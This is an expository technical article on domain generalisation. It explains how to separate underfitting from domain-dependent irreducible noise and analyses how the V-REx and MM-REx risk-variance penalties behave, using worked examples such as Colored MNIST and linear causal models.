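# Distinguishing underfitting from irreducible noise when comparing risks across domains

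## Why a model's risk differs between domains

In machine learning, domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on a new source. The sources might be hospitals, cameras, survey years or groups of people. Researchers call each source a *domain* or *environment* and treat it as a distribution of inputs and labels. A model trained on several domains usually has a higher average error in some than in others. Many training methods respond to these differences, either by giving more weight to the domain with the highest error or by making the errors more equal.

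A model may have higher error in one domain because it fits that domain badly, which more data, longer training or a better architecture can fix. Alternatively, the labels in that domain may be harder to predict from the recorded inputs, in which case no amount of training will close the gap. For example, a clinic that records only age and sex will usually predict heart disease less well than one that also runs blood tests, however good its software. Both problems raise the average error, so we can't tell from the average alone which one is responsible.

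### Learning from several domains

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a standard formal statement of the task, in which a learner has samples from a finite number of the possible domains and must find a predictor whose outputs match the labels across all of them. The learner has no data from the unseen domains, not even unlabelled inputs, so it cannot succeed on arbitrary new domains. Every method therefore assumes something about how the new domains will resemble the old. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) assume that test domains will differ in the same ways as the training domains, but perhaps more strongly. The practical version of their method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the errors across training domains.

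The error in question is the *risk*, a model's expected loss in one domain. For a model $f$, a loss function $\ell$ and a domain $e$ with distribution $P_e$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, it is

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right].$$

Nobody can compute a domain's risk exactly, because it is the average loss over every case the domain could produce. Developers can instead compute the *training risk*, the average loss on that domain's training data. The default way to train is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all the training examples, so a domain with nine times as much data as another counts nine times as much.

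Under *covariate shift*, domains differ in how often particular inputs occur, but the label depends on the input in the same way. For example, one hospital can see older patients than another, while patients with the same test results face the same odds at both. Sometimes the relation between an input and the label changes as well, and such an input is called a *spurious feature*. Krueger and colleagues repeat a well-known example of an image classifier that fails to recognise cows on a beach because it has learned to identify cows by the grass behind them.

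A *structural causal model* describes such differences using a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a random noise term. A new domain corresponds to an intervention that changes some of these functions, typically those for the inputs, while leaving the label's function unchanged. A *causal* predictor uses only the causes of the label, and an *anti-causal* predictor uses only its effects.

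### Three parts of a risk

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare three predictors: the best possible one given the inputs, the best one in the chosen class of models, and the one that training actually produced. Within a single domain, the comparison splits the risk into three parts:

$$R_e(f) = \underbrace{R_e^{*}}_{\text{Bayes risk}} + \underbrace{\left(R_e^{\mathcal{F}} - R_e^{*}\right)}_{\text{model-class gap}} + \underbrace{\left(R_e(f) - R_e^{\mathcal{F}}\right)}_{\text{excess risk}}$$

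The *Bayes risk* $R_e^{*}$, or *irreducible noise*, is the loss of the best possible predictor using the given inputs. The *lowest achievable risk* $R_e^{\mathcal{F}}$ is the smallest risk that any model in the class $\mathcal{F}$ can reach in the domain. It is never below the Bayes risk, and it is higher when the class is too narrow, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The *excess risk*, or *regret*, is the difference between the actual model's risk and the lowest achievable risk. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) define regret this way in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* and allow for a class that does not contain the model with the Bayes risk.

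More data and better optimisation reduce the excess risk, a richer model class narrows the model-class gap, and only new inputs lower the Bayes risk. *Underfitting*, in the sense of having a higher risk than another predictor could reach from the same inputs, covers both the model-class gap and the excess risk.

Each domain's lowest achievable risk is the risk of the model that suits it best, and two domains may favour different models. A single model used for both is a compromise, so it can have excess risk in one of them even after unlimited training on unlimited data.

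Noise is *domain-dependent* when the Bayes risk differs between domains. Krueger and colleagues use "domain-heteroskedastic" for the narrower case where the same input has a less predictable label in one domain than in another. Covariate shift can also make the Bayes risk differ. If outcomes are harder to predict for older patients, a hospital that sees more of them has a higher Bayes risk, even though each patient would have the same outcome probabilities at either hospital.

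Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, make a closely related split for groups of people. They write the difference in error between two groups as a difference in noise plus differences in bias and variance, where bias reflects the choice of model and variance reflects which training examples it happened to receive. They prove that if the noise differs between the groups, no model can have the same expected error in both unless it has extra information or predicts worse than the best possible predictor. Noise does not fully explain every gap, however. In one experiment, they used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often the model missed high earners among men and among women. The difference between the two rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, which means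 that much of it was not due to noise.

Researchers disagree about whether the model-class gap is irreducible. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring the uncertainty of language-model agents, describes two schools. One counts the error of the best model in the class as irreducible, since infinite data will not remove it. The other considers that error reducible, since a better-suited class would remove it, and reserves "irreducible" for uncertainty that no possible model could reduce. The distinction matters because a method that subtracts the lowest risk the model class can achieve from each domain's risk treats the model-class gap as noise. It therefore treats a domain in which every available model does badly the same as a domain with unpredictable labels.

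Limits on computing power also make underfitting harder to distinguish from irreducible noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss pseudorandom generators, programs that expand a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the string, but without it, no observer with realistic computing power can tell the string from coin flips. If such a program generated one domain's labels from the inputs, the Bayes risk there would be zero, but no feasible model would do noticeably better than guessing. The loss that remains after a very large training run is therefore not always noise in the strict sense, although in practice it may as well be treated as noise.

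### Noise depends on the inputs and the loss

The Bayes risk is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of unobserved variables, which implies that a new measurement can turn noise into signal. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a simple example in which two classes of points overlap along a line, so the class of a point near the middle is a matter of chance. Adding a second feature spreads the points over a plane, where a boundary separates the classes completely.

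This matters in medicine because patients rarely all take the same tests. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has all the other's tests plus more, its lowest achievable loss is no higher. The proof requires only that the model can ignore the extra tests. They also predicted cardiovascular disease in 17,005 adults from NHANES, a US health survey, changing only which features the model could use for each of three groups. The spread between the groups' estimated lowest losses rose from 0.04 to 0.07. They had chosen the features to produce such a spread, but real records can be uneven without anyone intending it. In another of their datasets, each of the four cardiology hospitals had recorded a different subset of the same clinical features.

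In the census data, Chen and colleagues' model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men among executives and managers. In all other occupations it missed 54% and 46%. They suggest one possible reason is that the recorded variables explain less of the variation in managers' pay for women than for men, in which case finer job categories would help.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, notes that adding a feature lowers noise on average but can raise it for particular cases. In its example, a property's recorded features make a sale seem almost impossible, but learning that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance of a sale towards one half, making the outcome harder to predict. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. So a new test can lower a hospital's Bayes risk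 while raising the model's excess risk there, at least until enough patients have taken it.

Errors in the inputs can also produce unequal risks, even when they are equally large in every domain. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyzes one regression line fitted to two groups. Random measurement error in the input weakens its apparent relation to the label, so the line is too flat, and the group whose average is further from the overall average has larger errors. Part of that is excess risk, since a line fitted to one group alone would have smaller errors on that group. The Bayes risks can differ too. Suppose the label is the input's true value, normally distributed with variance $s^2$, and the measured input is that value plus an independent normal error with variance $t^2$. The best predictor then has a mean squared error of $s^2t^2/(s^2+t^2)$, which is larger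 in the group with the larger $s^2$ even though $t^2$ is the same in both.

### Two cases with the same risks

A small example with squared error shows the ambiguity precisely. Suppose the only input $x$ is 0 in domain A and 1 in domain B, and the current model ignores $x$ and outputs one constant.

In case U, for underfitting, every target is 0 in domain A and 1 in domain B, and 90% of the data comes from A. ERM chooses the constant $c = 0.1$, which minimises $0.9c^2 + 0.1(1-c)^2$. The risk is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ in A and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ in B.

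In case N (noise), each target in domain A is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and each target in domain B is +0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability. The best constant prediction is 0, regardless of how much of the data comes from each domain. Its squared error is 0.01 on every example in A and 0.81 on every example in B.

| | Case U, domain A | Case U, domain B | Case N, domain A | Case N, domain B |
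|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 0 | 1 | ±0.1 | ±0.9 |
| Model's output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Bayes risk | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Excess risk | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of the best model that uses $x$ | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The model-class gap is zero in every case, because some constant is ideal for each domain alone. In case U, the ideal constants are 0 and 1, and the model outputs 0.1, a compromise closer to the larger domain's ideal.

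Once the model can use $x$, outputting $x$ removes all the loss in both domains in case U. In case N, the average target is 0 at either value of $x$, so the best output is still 0 and the loss does not change. A method that used only the risks 0.01 and 0.81 to choose where to train further would have to make the same choice in both cases, and in case N the extra training would be wasted.

The individual errors do differ. In case U the model's prediction is 0.9 too low on every example from B, while in case N it is too low as often as it is too high. This difference is easy to notice with one binary input, but with thousands of inputs a pattern in the errors may be very hard to find, and failing to find one does not prove that there is none.

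The conclusion about case N also depends on the choice of loss. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) derive the measure of uncertainty from the loss. Squared error gives the variance, and log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual outcome, gives the entropy. They state this for a predictor's own beliefs, but the same calculation with a domain's true label distribution gives the domain's Bayes risk.

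In case N, the variance of the targets is still 0.01 in A and 0.81 in B, but their entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in both, because each domain has two equally likely values. Suppose A again supplies 90% of the data. A model that ignores $x$ will give a probability of 45% to each of ±0.1 and 5% to each of ±0.9, so its log-loss risk will be about 0.80 in A and 3.00 in B. A model that uses $x$ lowers both risks to 0.69. Using $x$ did not reduce the risk under squared error, but under log loss it removes the whole gap between the domains, so the gap here comes from underfitting rather than domain-dependent noise.

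### What a low training risk can mean

Low risks are no easier to interpret than high ones. Domain A has the lower risk in both cases above. In case N this is because its labels are less noisy, and in case U it is because domain A supplied most of the data, so the model fits it better. A low training risk can also come from a spurious feature that predicts the labels in that domain, or from the model memorising labels.

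Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, shows how a spurious feature can make a model's risk differ between domains. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit is either red or green. The shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. A green digit has an 80% chance of being labelled as the higher class in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A model that relies on colour therefore has a lower risk in the second training domain than in the first. Krueger and colleagues report that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test domain, far worse than chance. A model given the digits in greyscale scored about 73% in both training and test.

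The model's risk is low in the second training domain because colour predicts the label there. Colour is one of the given inputs, so it lowers that domain's Bayes risk as well as the model's own risk. No predictor makes fewer mistakes in either training domain than one that uses colour alone. A model can therefore have no excess risk in any training domain and still fail in a new one.

Krueger and colleagues point out that colour and shape cannot support more than 85% accuracy on the training data, so ERM must have memorised some labels to reach 87.4% in the same experiment. Large networks can memorise nearly every training label. The training risks of all domains then fall towards zero and the gap between them disappears, but predictions on new examples do not improve. In case N, for instance, if every example has a meaningless serial number as a second input, the model can store each target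 under its number, and both training risks fall to zero. If the model answers a new example with a target stored from the same domain, the sign is wrong half the time, and the true risks are 0.02 in A and 1.62 in B, twice the Bayes risk in each domain.

Testing on held-out data from the same domains will reveal memorised labels but not reliance on a spurious feature, which works just as well on held-out examples from its own domain. It also does not show whether a lower risk in one domain comes from a better fit or from lower noise.

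Krueger and colleagues acknowledged that their method, REx, "does not distinguish between underfitting and inherent noise", and so can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere, even when some examples are less noisy than others. They thought a rival method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), had an advantage when some domains are intrinsically harder, because it looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every domain. For any method that compares domains by their risks, this leaves open what further evidence would show whether a high risk comes from the model or from noise in the labels, and how reliable that evidence can be when nobody knows the noise level in advance.

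## How V-REx penalises differences in risk, and when this helps

V-REx adds a penalty for differences in risk between training domains, whatever their cause. A model can reduce this penalty by lowering its risk in the domains where it performs badly, or by raising it where it performs well. Raising the risk in a domain can help when the low risk comes from a spurious feature, or when the model has fitted that domain at the expense of another.

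### The penalty and its gradient

For $m$ training domains with risks $R_1, \dots, R_m$ and mean risk $\bar{R}$, V-REx minimises

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta \,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(R_e - \bar{R}\right)^2.$$

$\beta \geq 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0$ only the sum of the risks remains, and minimising it is the same as ERM if every domain supplies the same amount of data. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the penalty forces the risks to be equal, even if their sum increases.

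The effect on training follows from the gradient. The variance equals the mean of the squared risks minus the square of their mean, so its derivative with respect to one domain's risk is $\frac{2}{m}(R_e - \bar{R})$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left[1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\left(R_e - \bar{R}\right)\right]\nabla_\theta R_e.$$

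Each training step therefore descends a weighted sum of the risks, where the bracket gives each domain's weight. Suppose two domains have risks 0.1 and 0.3, and $\beta = 100$. The mean is 0.2, so the weights are $1 - 10 = -9$ and $1 + 10 = 11$. Because the first weight is negative, training pushes the lower risk up. A domain's weight becomes negative once its risk is more than $m/2\beta$ below the mean, which is only 0.01 here.

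The lower risk doesn't always rise, because the same change to the model affects both domains. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the lower and higher risks, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the lower risk by about $\eta\,(9\lVert g_1\rVert^2 - 11\, g_1 \cdot g_2)$. The lower risk therefore rises when the gradients are orthogonal, but both risks fall when the gradients are identical. So the penalty mostly raises the lower risk once no change to the model would reduce both.

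Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, derive the same upward push for two domains and test the penalty when training a 14-billion-parameter language model. Their domains were different ways of putting the same request. Some had answers that a program could check, such as multiple-choice questions, and others were open-ended, so another model had to judge the response. Adding the penalty reduced the share of safety requests for which the model handled every version correctly from 71.15% to 35.40%. In mathematics, where a program could check most answers, the share fell only from 64.60% to 60.71%.

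They argue that the penalty made the model worse on checkable questions so that its risk there matched its risk on open-ended ones. Their main results combine the two formats, so the figures are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. Their remedy treats the risk on checkable questions as a fixed target, so the penalty changes only the open-ended risk. This raised the safety figure to 84.62%, but it requires knowing in advance which domain to trust.

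### Extrapolating past the worst domain

The negative weights have a clearer meaning in MM-REx, the minimax version of the method, which minimises

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R_e \;=\; (1 - m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e + \lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e.$$

With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst domain. This is *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), or worst-case training. With a negative $\lambda_{\min}$, every domain except the worst gets weight $\lambda_{\min}$, and the worst gets $1 - (m-1)\lambda_{\min}$, which is more than one.

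A risk is an average over a distribution, so the risk on a mixture of two domains is the weighted average of their risks, with the same weights. Negative weights extend the line between two domains beyond its ends. In Colored MNIST, 80% of green digits are in the higher class in the first training domain and 90% in the second. Weights of 8 and −7 give the test domain, where the share is $8 \times 80\% - 7 \times 90\% = 10\%$.

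The same sum predicts error in the test domain. A model that uses only colour misclassifies 20% of digits in the first training domain and 10% in the second, so its test error is $8 \times 20\% - 7 \times 10\% = 90\%$. A model that uses shape has an error of 25% in both training domains and in the test domain. With $\lambda_{\min} = -7$, MM-REx guards against high error in the test domain without using any data from it.

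This works because the test domain lies on the line through the training domains. In other problems, the shift may be in a different direction, and an extrapolated combination of the training domains may not describe any possible domain. Krueger and colleagues point out that such a combination can assign negative probabilities to some examples.

Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable than MM-REx, and recommend it for practical use. More recently, *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies the variance penalty when looking for directions in a language model's internal activity that represent a concept. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) replace the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, and show that the result is equivalent to MM-REx. The variance penalty pushes the risks together less strongly as the gap between them closes,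 whereas with two domains the standard deviation pushes equally hard however small the gap is.

### When a low risk comes from a spurious feature

Colored MNIST is the standard case in which raising a low risk is right. According to Xie and colleagues, a program flips a random quarter of the shape-based labels, then chooses each digit's colour from the resulting label. How reliably colour indicates the label depends on the domain. The label flips add equal noise in every domain, so a model that uses only shape has the same lowest achievable risk in each. Any gap between a model's training risks therefore shows that it is using colour.

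A simplified model shows how the penalty acts on that gap. Suppose the model follows colour on a random fraction $t$ of the digits and shape on the rest, and count its risk as the share of digits it gets wrong. Its risks in the two training domains are $0.25 - 0.05t$ and $0.25 - 0.15t$, and the V-REx objective is

$$0.5 - 0.2\,t + 0.0025\,\beta t^2.$$

Using colour reduces both training risks, so ERM gives $t = 1$. Worst-case training gives the same result, because colour helps even in the worse of the two domains. V-REx gives $t = 40/\beta$ when $\beta$ is above 40, so the model still follows colour on 10% of the digits at $\beta = 400$ and on 1% at $\beta = 4{,}000$. No finite penalty makes V-REx stop using colour completely, but MM-REx stops using it entirely when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below $-0.5$.

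*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) finds the same gradual decline in a more general analysis. As the penalty gets stronger, V-REx keeps reducing the model's reliance on a spurious feature, but some reliance remains at any finite strength. The paper derives this for a small linear model and also observes it in neural networks. The result assumes that a model that ignores its inputs would have the same risk in every domain. Otherwise, the penalty gains an extra term that can change whether the model starts to use the spurious feature.

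They also found that strong penalties can damage useful features. The damage began at lower penalty strengths with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192. In a small sample, a useful feature can seem to vary between domains by chance.

In the original experiment, the penalty worked well:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
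| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Worst-case training | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Best possible using shape | 75% | 75% |

V-REx's accuracy was about 16 points lower than ERM's in training but more than 51 points higher in the test domain. The differences between V-REx, IRM and MM-REx are small compared with the variation between runs. Krueger and colleagues mark some of the results as tuned on the test set, which would be impossible for an unseen domain. The experiment therefore shows that equalising risks can remove a spurious feature, but it is weaker evidence that a user would find the right settings.

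When to turn the penalty up is an important setting, and Krueger and colleagues got the best results by doing so after about 100 passes through the data. A strong penalty applied before the model has learned anything useful keeps it giving the same answer to every input, because that is the easiest way to make the risks equal. If the penalty comes too late, the model has already closed most of the gap between the risks by memorising labels. The best time was when the model's accuracy on training data began to diverge from its accuracy on held-out data. Krueger and colleagues based this rule on Colored MNIST runs and say that it needs testing on another task.

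Equal risks alone are also not enough. Xie and colleagues trained a model to bring both training risks to a set value, first 0.5 and later a much higher one, instead of minimising them. The model ignored the digit's shape. It did about as well with half the labels flipped, which makes shape uninformative, as with a quarter flipped. After 100 passes through the data it followed colour, and after 200 it followed the opposite of colour. Many bad models have nearly equal risks, so V-REx also depends on the first term of its objective, which favours the equal-risk model with the lowest risk.

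### When a high risk comes from neglect

A model with limited capacity may fit a large domain well and a small one badly. In case U from the previous section, the targets were 0 in domain A, which supplied 90% of the data, and 1 in domain B. ERM's constant output of 0.1 had risks of 0.01 in A and 0.81 in B. A constant $c$ has risks of $c^2$ in A and $(1-c)^2$ in B, which are equal only at $c = 0.5$, where both are 0.25.

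The variance penalty only partly explains this change. V-REx adds up the domains' risks without weighting them by how much data each one supplies, and $c^2 + (1-c)^2$ is smallest at 0.5, so in this example V-REx would output 0.5 even with $\beta = 0$. If A's data came from nine separate domains, all with target 0, equal weights would give 0.1 again, and only the penalty would move the output towards 0.5.

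Whether risks of 0.25 in both domains are better than 0.01 in A and 0.81 in B depends on where people will use the model. Equalising the risks raises the average risk on the original mix of data from 0.09 to 0.25, but lowers the worst risk from 0.81 to 0.25. If a share $q$ of future cases comes from B, an output of 0.1 has an average risk of $0.01 + 0.8q$, while an output of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 whatever $q$ is. Equal risks therefore give a lower average only if B makes up more than 30% of future cases. Someone might prefer them even when B's share is smaller if A and B were groups of people, since some researchers define fairness as equal risk across groups.

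Neither output fits well, though. The penalty has redistributed the excess risk across domains and reduced its sum from 0.82 to 0.5, but all of the risk still comes from underfitting, because the model ignores the input $x$.

Making risks equal can raise the risk in every training domain. Krueger and colleagues describe a model that must guess, with no information about an input, whether it is "costly" or "cheap". Suppose missing a costly input has a loss of 3 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, and costly inputs make up 10% of one training domain and 20% of the other. A model that always guesses "cheap" has risks of 0.3 and 0.6, and both ERM and worst-case training would choose it.

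To make the risks equal, the model must guess "costly" 75% of the time, which gives a risk of 0.75 in both domains. Its risk stays at 0.75 for any mix of inputs, so it does better than always guessing "cheap" only where more than 25% of inputs are costly. Neither training domain has that many costly inputs, so the change makes sense only under REx's assumption that new domains may differ more than the training domains do.

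Krueger and colleagues built three variants of Colored MNIST to test V-REx when domains also differ in their inputs. The first varied the balance between low and high digits across the training domains. The second removed 0 and 5 and varied how often 1, 2, 6 and 7 appeared. The third used two versions of each colour and varied how common each version was. Only the second and third are pure covariate shift in the features they alter, because the first also changes how common each label is. Colour remained a spurious feature in all three.

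With the settings that IRM's developers had chosen, V-REx had higher test accuracy than IRM on all three variants. Krueger and colleagues then tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 4.4% of trials on the first variant, 23.7% on the second and 2.0% on the third.

These variants don't show that the penalty fixes underfitting. A network large enough to memorise the training set doesn't lack capacity, and V-REx could have done better because it removed the colour feature more reliably when the inputs were unbalanced. Comparing V-REx with ERM under equal domain weights, on a task without a spurious feature, would isolate the benefit that case U illustrates.

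### When equal risks reveal the causes of a label

Krueger and colleagues also prove two theorems in which a model with equal risks across domains must learn how the label depends on its causes. Both theorems assume that the inputs include all of those causes and that domains differ through interventions on the inputs. They also require the risks to be exactly equal and the model to have the lowest risk of all models that meet this condition.

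A small example, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, use to introduce their own method, shows why this can work. The input $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes a second input $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

The label noise $N_Y$ has variance 1 in every domain. Let $v$ be the variance of both $X_1$ and $N_2$, and suppose it differs between domains. All three variables $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent with mean zero. A model that predicts $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ then has the mean squared error

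$$R = (1 - b_2)^2 + v\left[(1 - b_1 - b_2)^2 + b_2^2\right].$$

Two domains with different values of $v$ have equal risks only if the square bracket is zero. That requires $b_2 = 0$ and $b_1 = 1$. These are the coefficients of the causal predictor, which has a risk of 1 in every domain.

With equal amounts of data from domains with $v = 1$ and $v = 4$, ERM instead chooses $b_1 = 5/7$ and $b_2 = 2/7$. Its risks are about 0.59 and 0.84, both below the causal predictor's risk of 1. In a new domain with $v = 100$, its risk rises to about 8.67, while the causal predictor's is still 1. As in Colored MNIST, ERM's low training risks come from a feature that becomes unreliable in the new domain.

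The first theorem extends this argument to any number of inputs in a linear model with normally distributed noise. It needs three different interventions on each input, each of which fixes that input at a chosen value. The proof supposes that the model has a wrong coefficient and takes the input with a wrong coefficient that is furthest downstream, so that changing it does not affect any other input whose coefficient is wrong. If $\alpha$ is the error in the coefficient and the intervention sets the input to $x$, the model's error is $\alpha x + S$, where $S$ includes the label noise and does not depend on $x$. The risk is

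$$\alpha^2x^2 + 2\alpha x\,\mathbb{E}[S] + \mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

This is a quadratic in $x$, which takes any given value at no more than two points, so three interventions with different values of $x$ cannot all give equal risks unless $\alpha = 0$.

The last term is the noise's contribution to the risk, which is the same in every domain because the interventions don't change the label's own equation. If the noise level varied by domain, differences in noise could cancel differences in the quadratic term, and a model with a wrong coefficient could pass the test of equal risks.

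The second theorem drops the restriction to linear models. It requires a *strictly proper* loss, such as log loss, whose expected value is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities. The domains must include every possible intervention on the inputs. Under these conditions, the only model whose risk is equal across domains and as low as possible is the one that gives the true distribution of the label given its causes.

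The equal-noise assumption here is that the label is equally hard to predict at every input, which statisticians call *homoskedasticity*. Under this assumption, the true model has the same risk in every domain. Otherwise, an intervention that made difficult inputs more common would raise even the true model's risk. Any other model must give different probabilities at some input, and it has a higher risk than the true model in the domain where that input always occurs.

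Krueger and colleagues offer the second theorem only as insight, since it requires data from every possible intervention, which nobody can collect. The first theorem requires more domains as the number of inputs grows, which is feasible in some experiments but not for images with thousands of pixels. An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, required the whole distribution of a model's errors to match across domains, but the theorems show that matching the average loss can be enough.

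Wang, Hu and colleagues further reduce the number of domains needed for linear models. Their method solves the same problem as MM-REx, with weights that add up to one and may be negative. They give conditions under which two domains are enough to identify the causal effect, however many inputs there are, even when an unobserved variable affects both the label and its causes. They explicitly assume that the average squared noise in the label is the same in every domain. Otherwise the causal predictor would have unequal risks, and the penalty would count against it.

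## What the variance penalty does when noise differs between domains

If labels are noisier in one domain than in another, even the best possible predictor has unequal risks. V-REx penalises that gap like any other. Better predictions can't close it, so the model can only reduce the penalty by predicting worse in the less noisy domain or by relying on different inputs.

### Wrong predictions in the less noisy domain

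In case N from the first section, the targets are ±0.1 in domain A and ±0.9 in domain B, and the only input, $x$, is 0 in A and 1 in B. The best output is 0 in both domains, and the resulting risks, 0.01 in A and 0.81 in B, are entirely noise.

Suppose the model can use $x$, and outputs $a$ in A and $b$ in B. The targets average zero, so its risks are $0.01 + a^2$ and $0.81 + b^2$. The variance of two risks is a quarter of the squared difference between them, so V-REx minimises

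$$0.82 + a^2 + b^2 + \frac{\beta}{4}\left(0.8 + b^2 - a^2\right)^2.$$

The best $b$ is 0, as it is for ERM, because any other value would add to B's risk and widen the gap. The best $a$ is also 0 as long as $\beta$ is no more than 2.5. Above that, the penalty saved by raising A's risk is worth more than the added loss, and the minimum is at

$$a^2 = 0.8 - \frac{2}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 10$ the model outputs about 0.77 or −0.77 in A, although every target there is within 0.1 of zero. This raises its risk in A from 0.01 to 0.61, while its risk in B stays at 0.81. With an unlimited penalty, its risk in A would also reach 0.81.

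Cases U and N have the same starting risks, so V-REx gives the domains the same weights in both. But in case U the model can use $x$ to remove all the loss, which also removes the penalty, while in case N no change to the model lowers the risk in B.

Case N is an example of covariate shift because the domains differ only in the value of $x$. REx's sensitivity to covariate shift is usually an advantage over IRM, but Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes a weakness when devoting more of the model's capacity to a high-risk domain doesn't reduce the risk there.

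This can also happen when the domains share inputs. Suppose $x$ is 1 for 10% of the examples in A and 90% of those in B. Outputting 0 everywhere gives a risk of 0.09 in A and 0.73 in B. At $\beta = 10$, V-REx instead outputs about ±0.70 whenever $x$ is 0, which raises the risks to 0.53 and 0.78. The risk rises in B, the noisier domain, because $x$ is 0 for 10% of its examples, and the model now gets those wrong.

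If the model can't use $x$, it must output the same constant $c$ in both domains, so its risks are $0.01 + c^2$ and $0.81 + c^2$. These differ by 0.8 for any $c$, which makes the penalty constant, so V-REx outputs 0 for every $\beta$, just as ERM does. With $x$, the model still can't predict whether a target is positive or negative, but it can tell which domain an example came from, so it can raise the risk in one domain only. Removing $x$ would prevent this in case N, but in case U it would remove the only information that predicts the label.

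### How the penalty can favour an effect over a cause

When a model has several inputs, unequal noise can also change which of them it relies on. The linear example from the previous section shows this once the noise in the label can vary too:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

The three noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. A model that predicts $b_1X_1 + b_2X_2$ has the error

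$$Y - b_1X_1 - b_2X_2 = (1 - b_1 - b_2)N_1 + (1 - b_2)N_Y - b_2N_2.$$

Because the terms are independent, the mean squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$R = (1 - b_1 - b_2)^2\sigma_1^2 + (1 - b_2)^2\sigma_Y^2 + b_2^2\sigma_2^2.$$

If a variance changes between domains, the surest way to keep the risk equal is to make that variance's coefficient in the risk zero. When only $\sigma_2^2$ changes, this requires $b_2 = 0$, and the lowest risk then comes from $b_1 = 1$, the causal predictor. When only $\sigma_Y^2$ changes, it requires $b_2 = 1$, and the lowest risk then comes from $b_1 = 0$, the anti-causal predictor, which uses $X_2$ alone. Because $X_2$ includes the label's own noise, this predictor's only error is $N_2$, however noisy $Y$ becomes.

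Krueger and colleagues worked out these two cases. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, considered every combination of changing variances:

| Noise whose variance changes | Equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk |
|---|---|
| $N_2$ | Causal ($b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0$) |
| $N_1$ and $N_2$ | Causal |
| $N_Y$ | Anti-causal ($b_1 = 0$, $b_2 = 1$) |
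| $N_1$ and $N_Y$ | Anti-causal |
| $N_1$ | A mixture, the same as ERM's |
| $N_Y$ and $N_2$ | None |
| All three | None |

The row for $N_1$ differs from their answer. They give the causal predictor if $\sigma_Y^2$ is smaller than $\sigma_2^2$ and the anti-causal one if it is larger. Equal risks require only $b_1 + b_2 = 1$ here, however, and minimising what is left of the formula gives

$$b_2 = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

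which lies strictly between 0 and 1 if both variances are positive. ERM finds the same coefficients. When only $N_1$ changes, the label depends on the two inputs in the same way everywhere, so the best predictor already has equal risks and the penalty has nothing to do.

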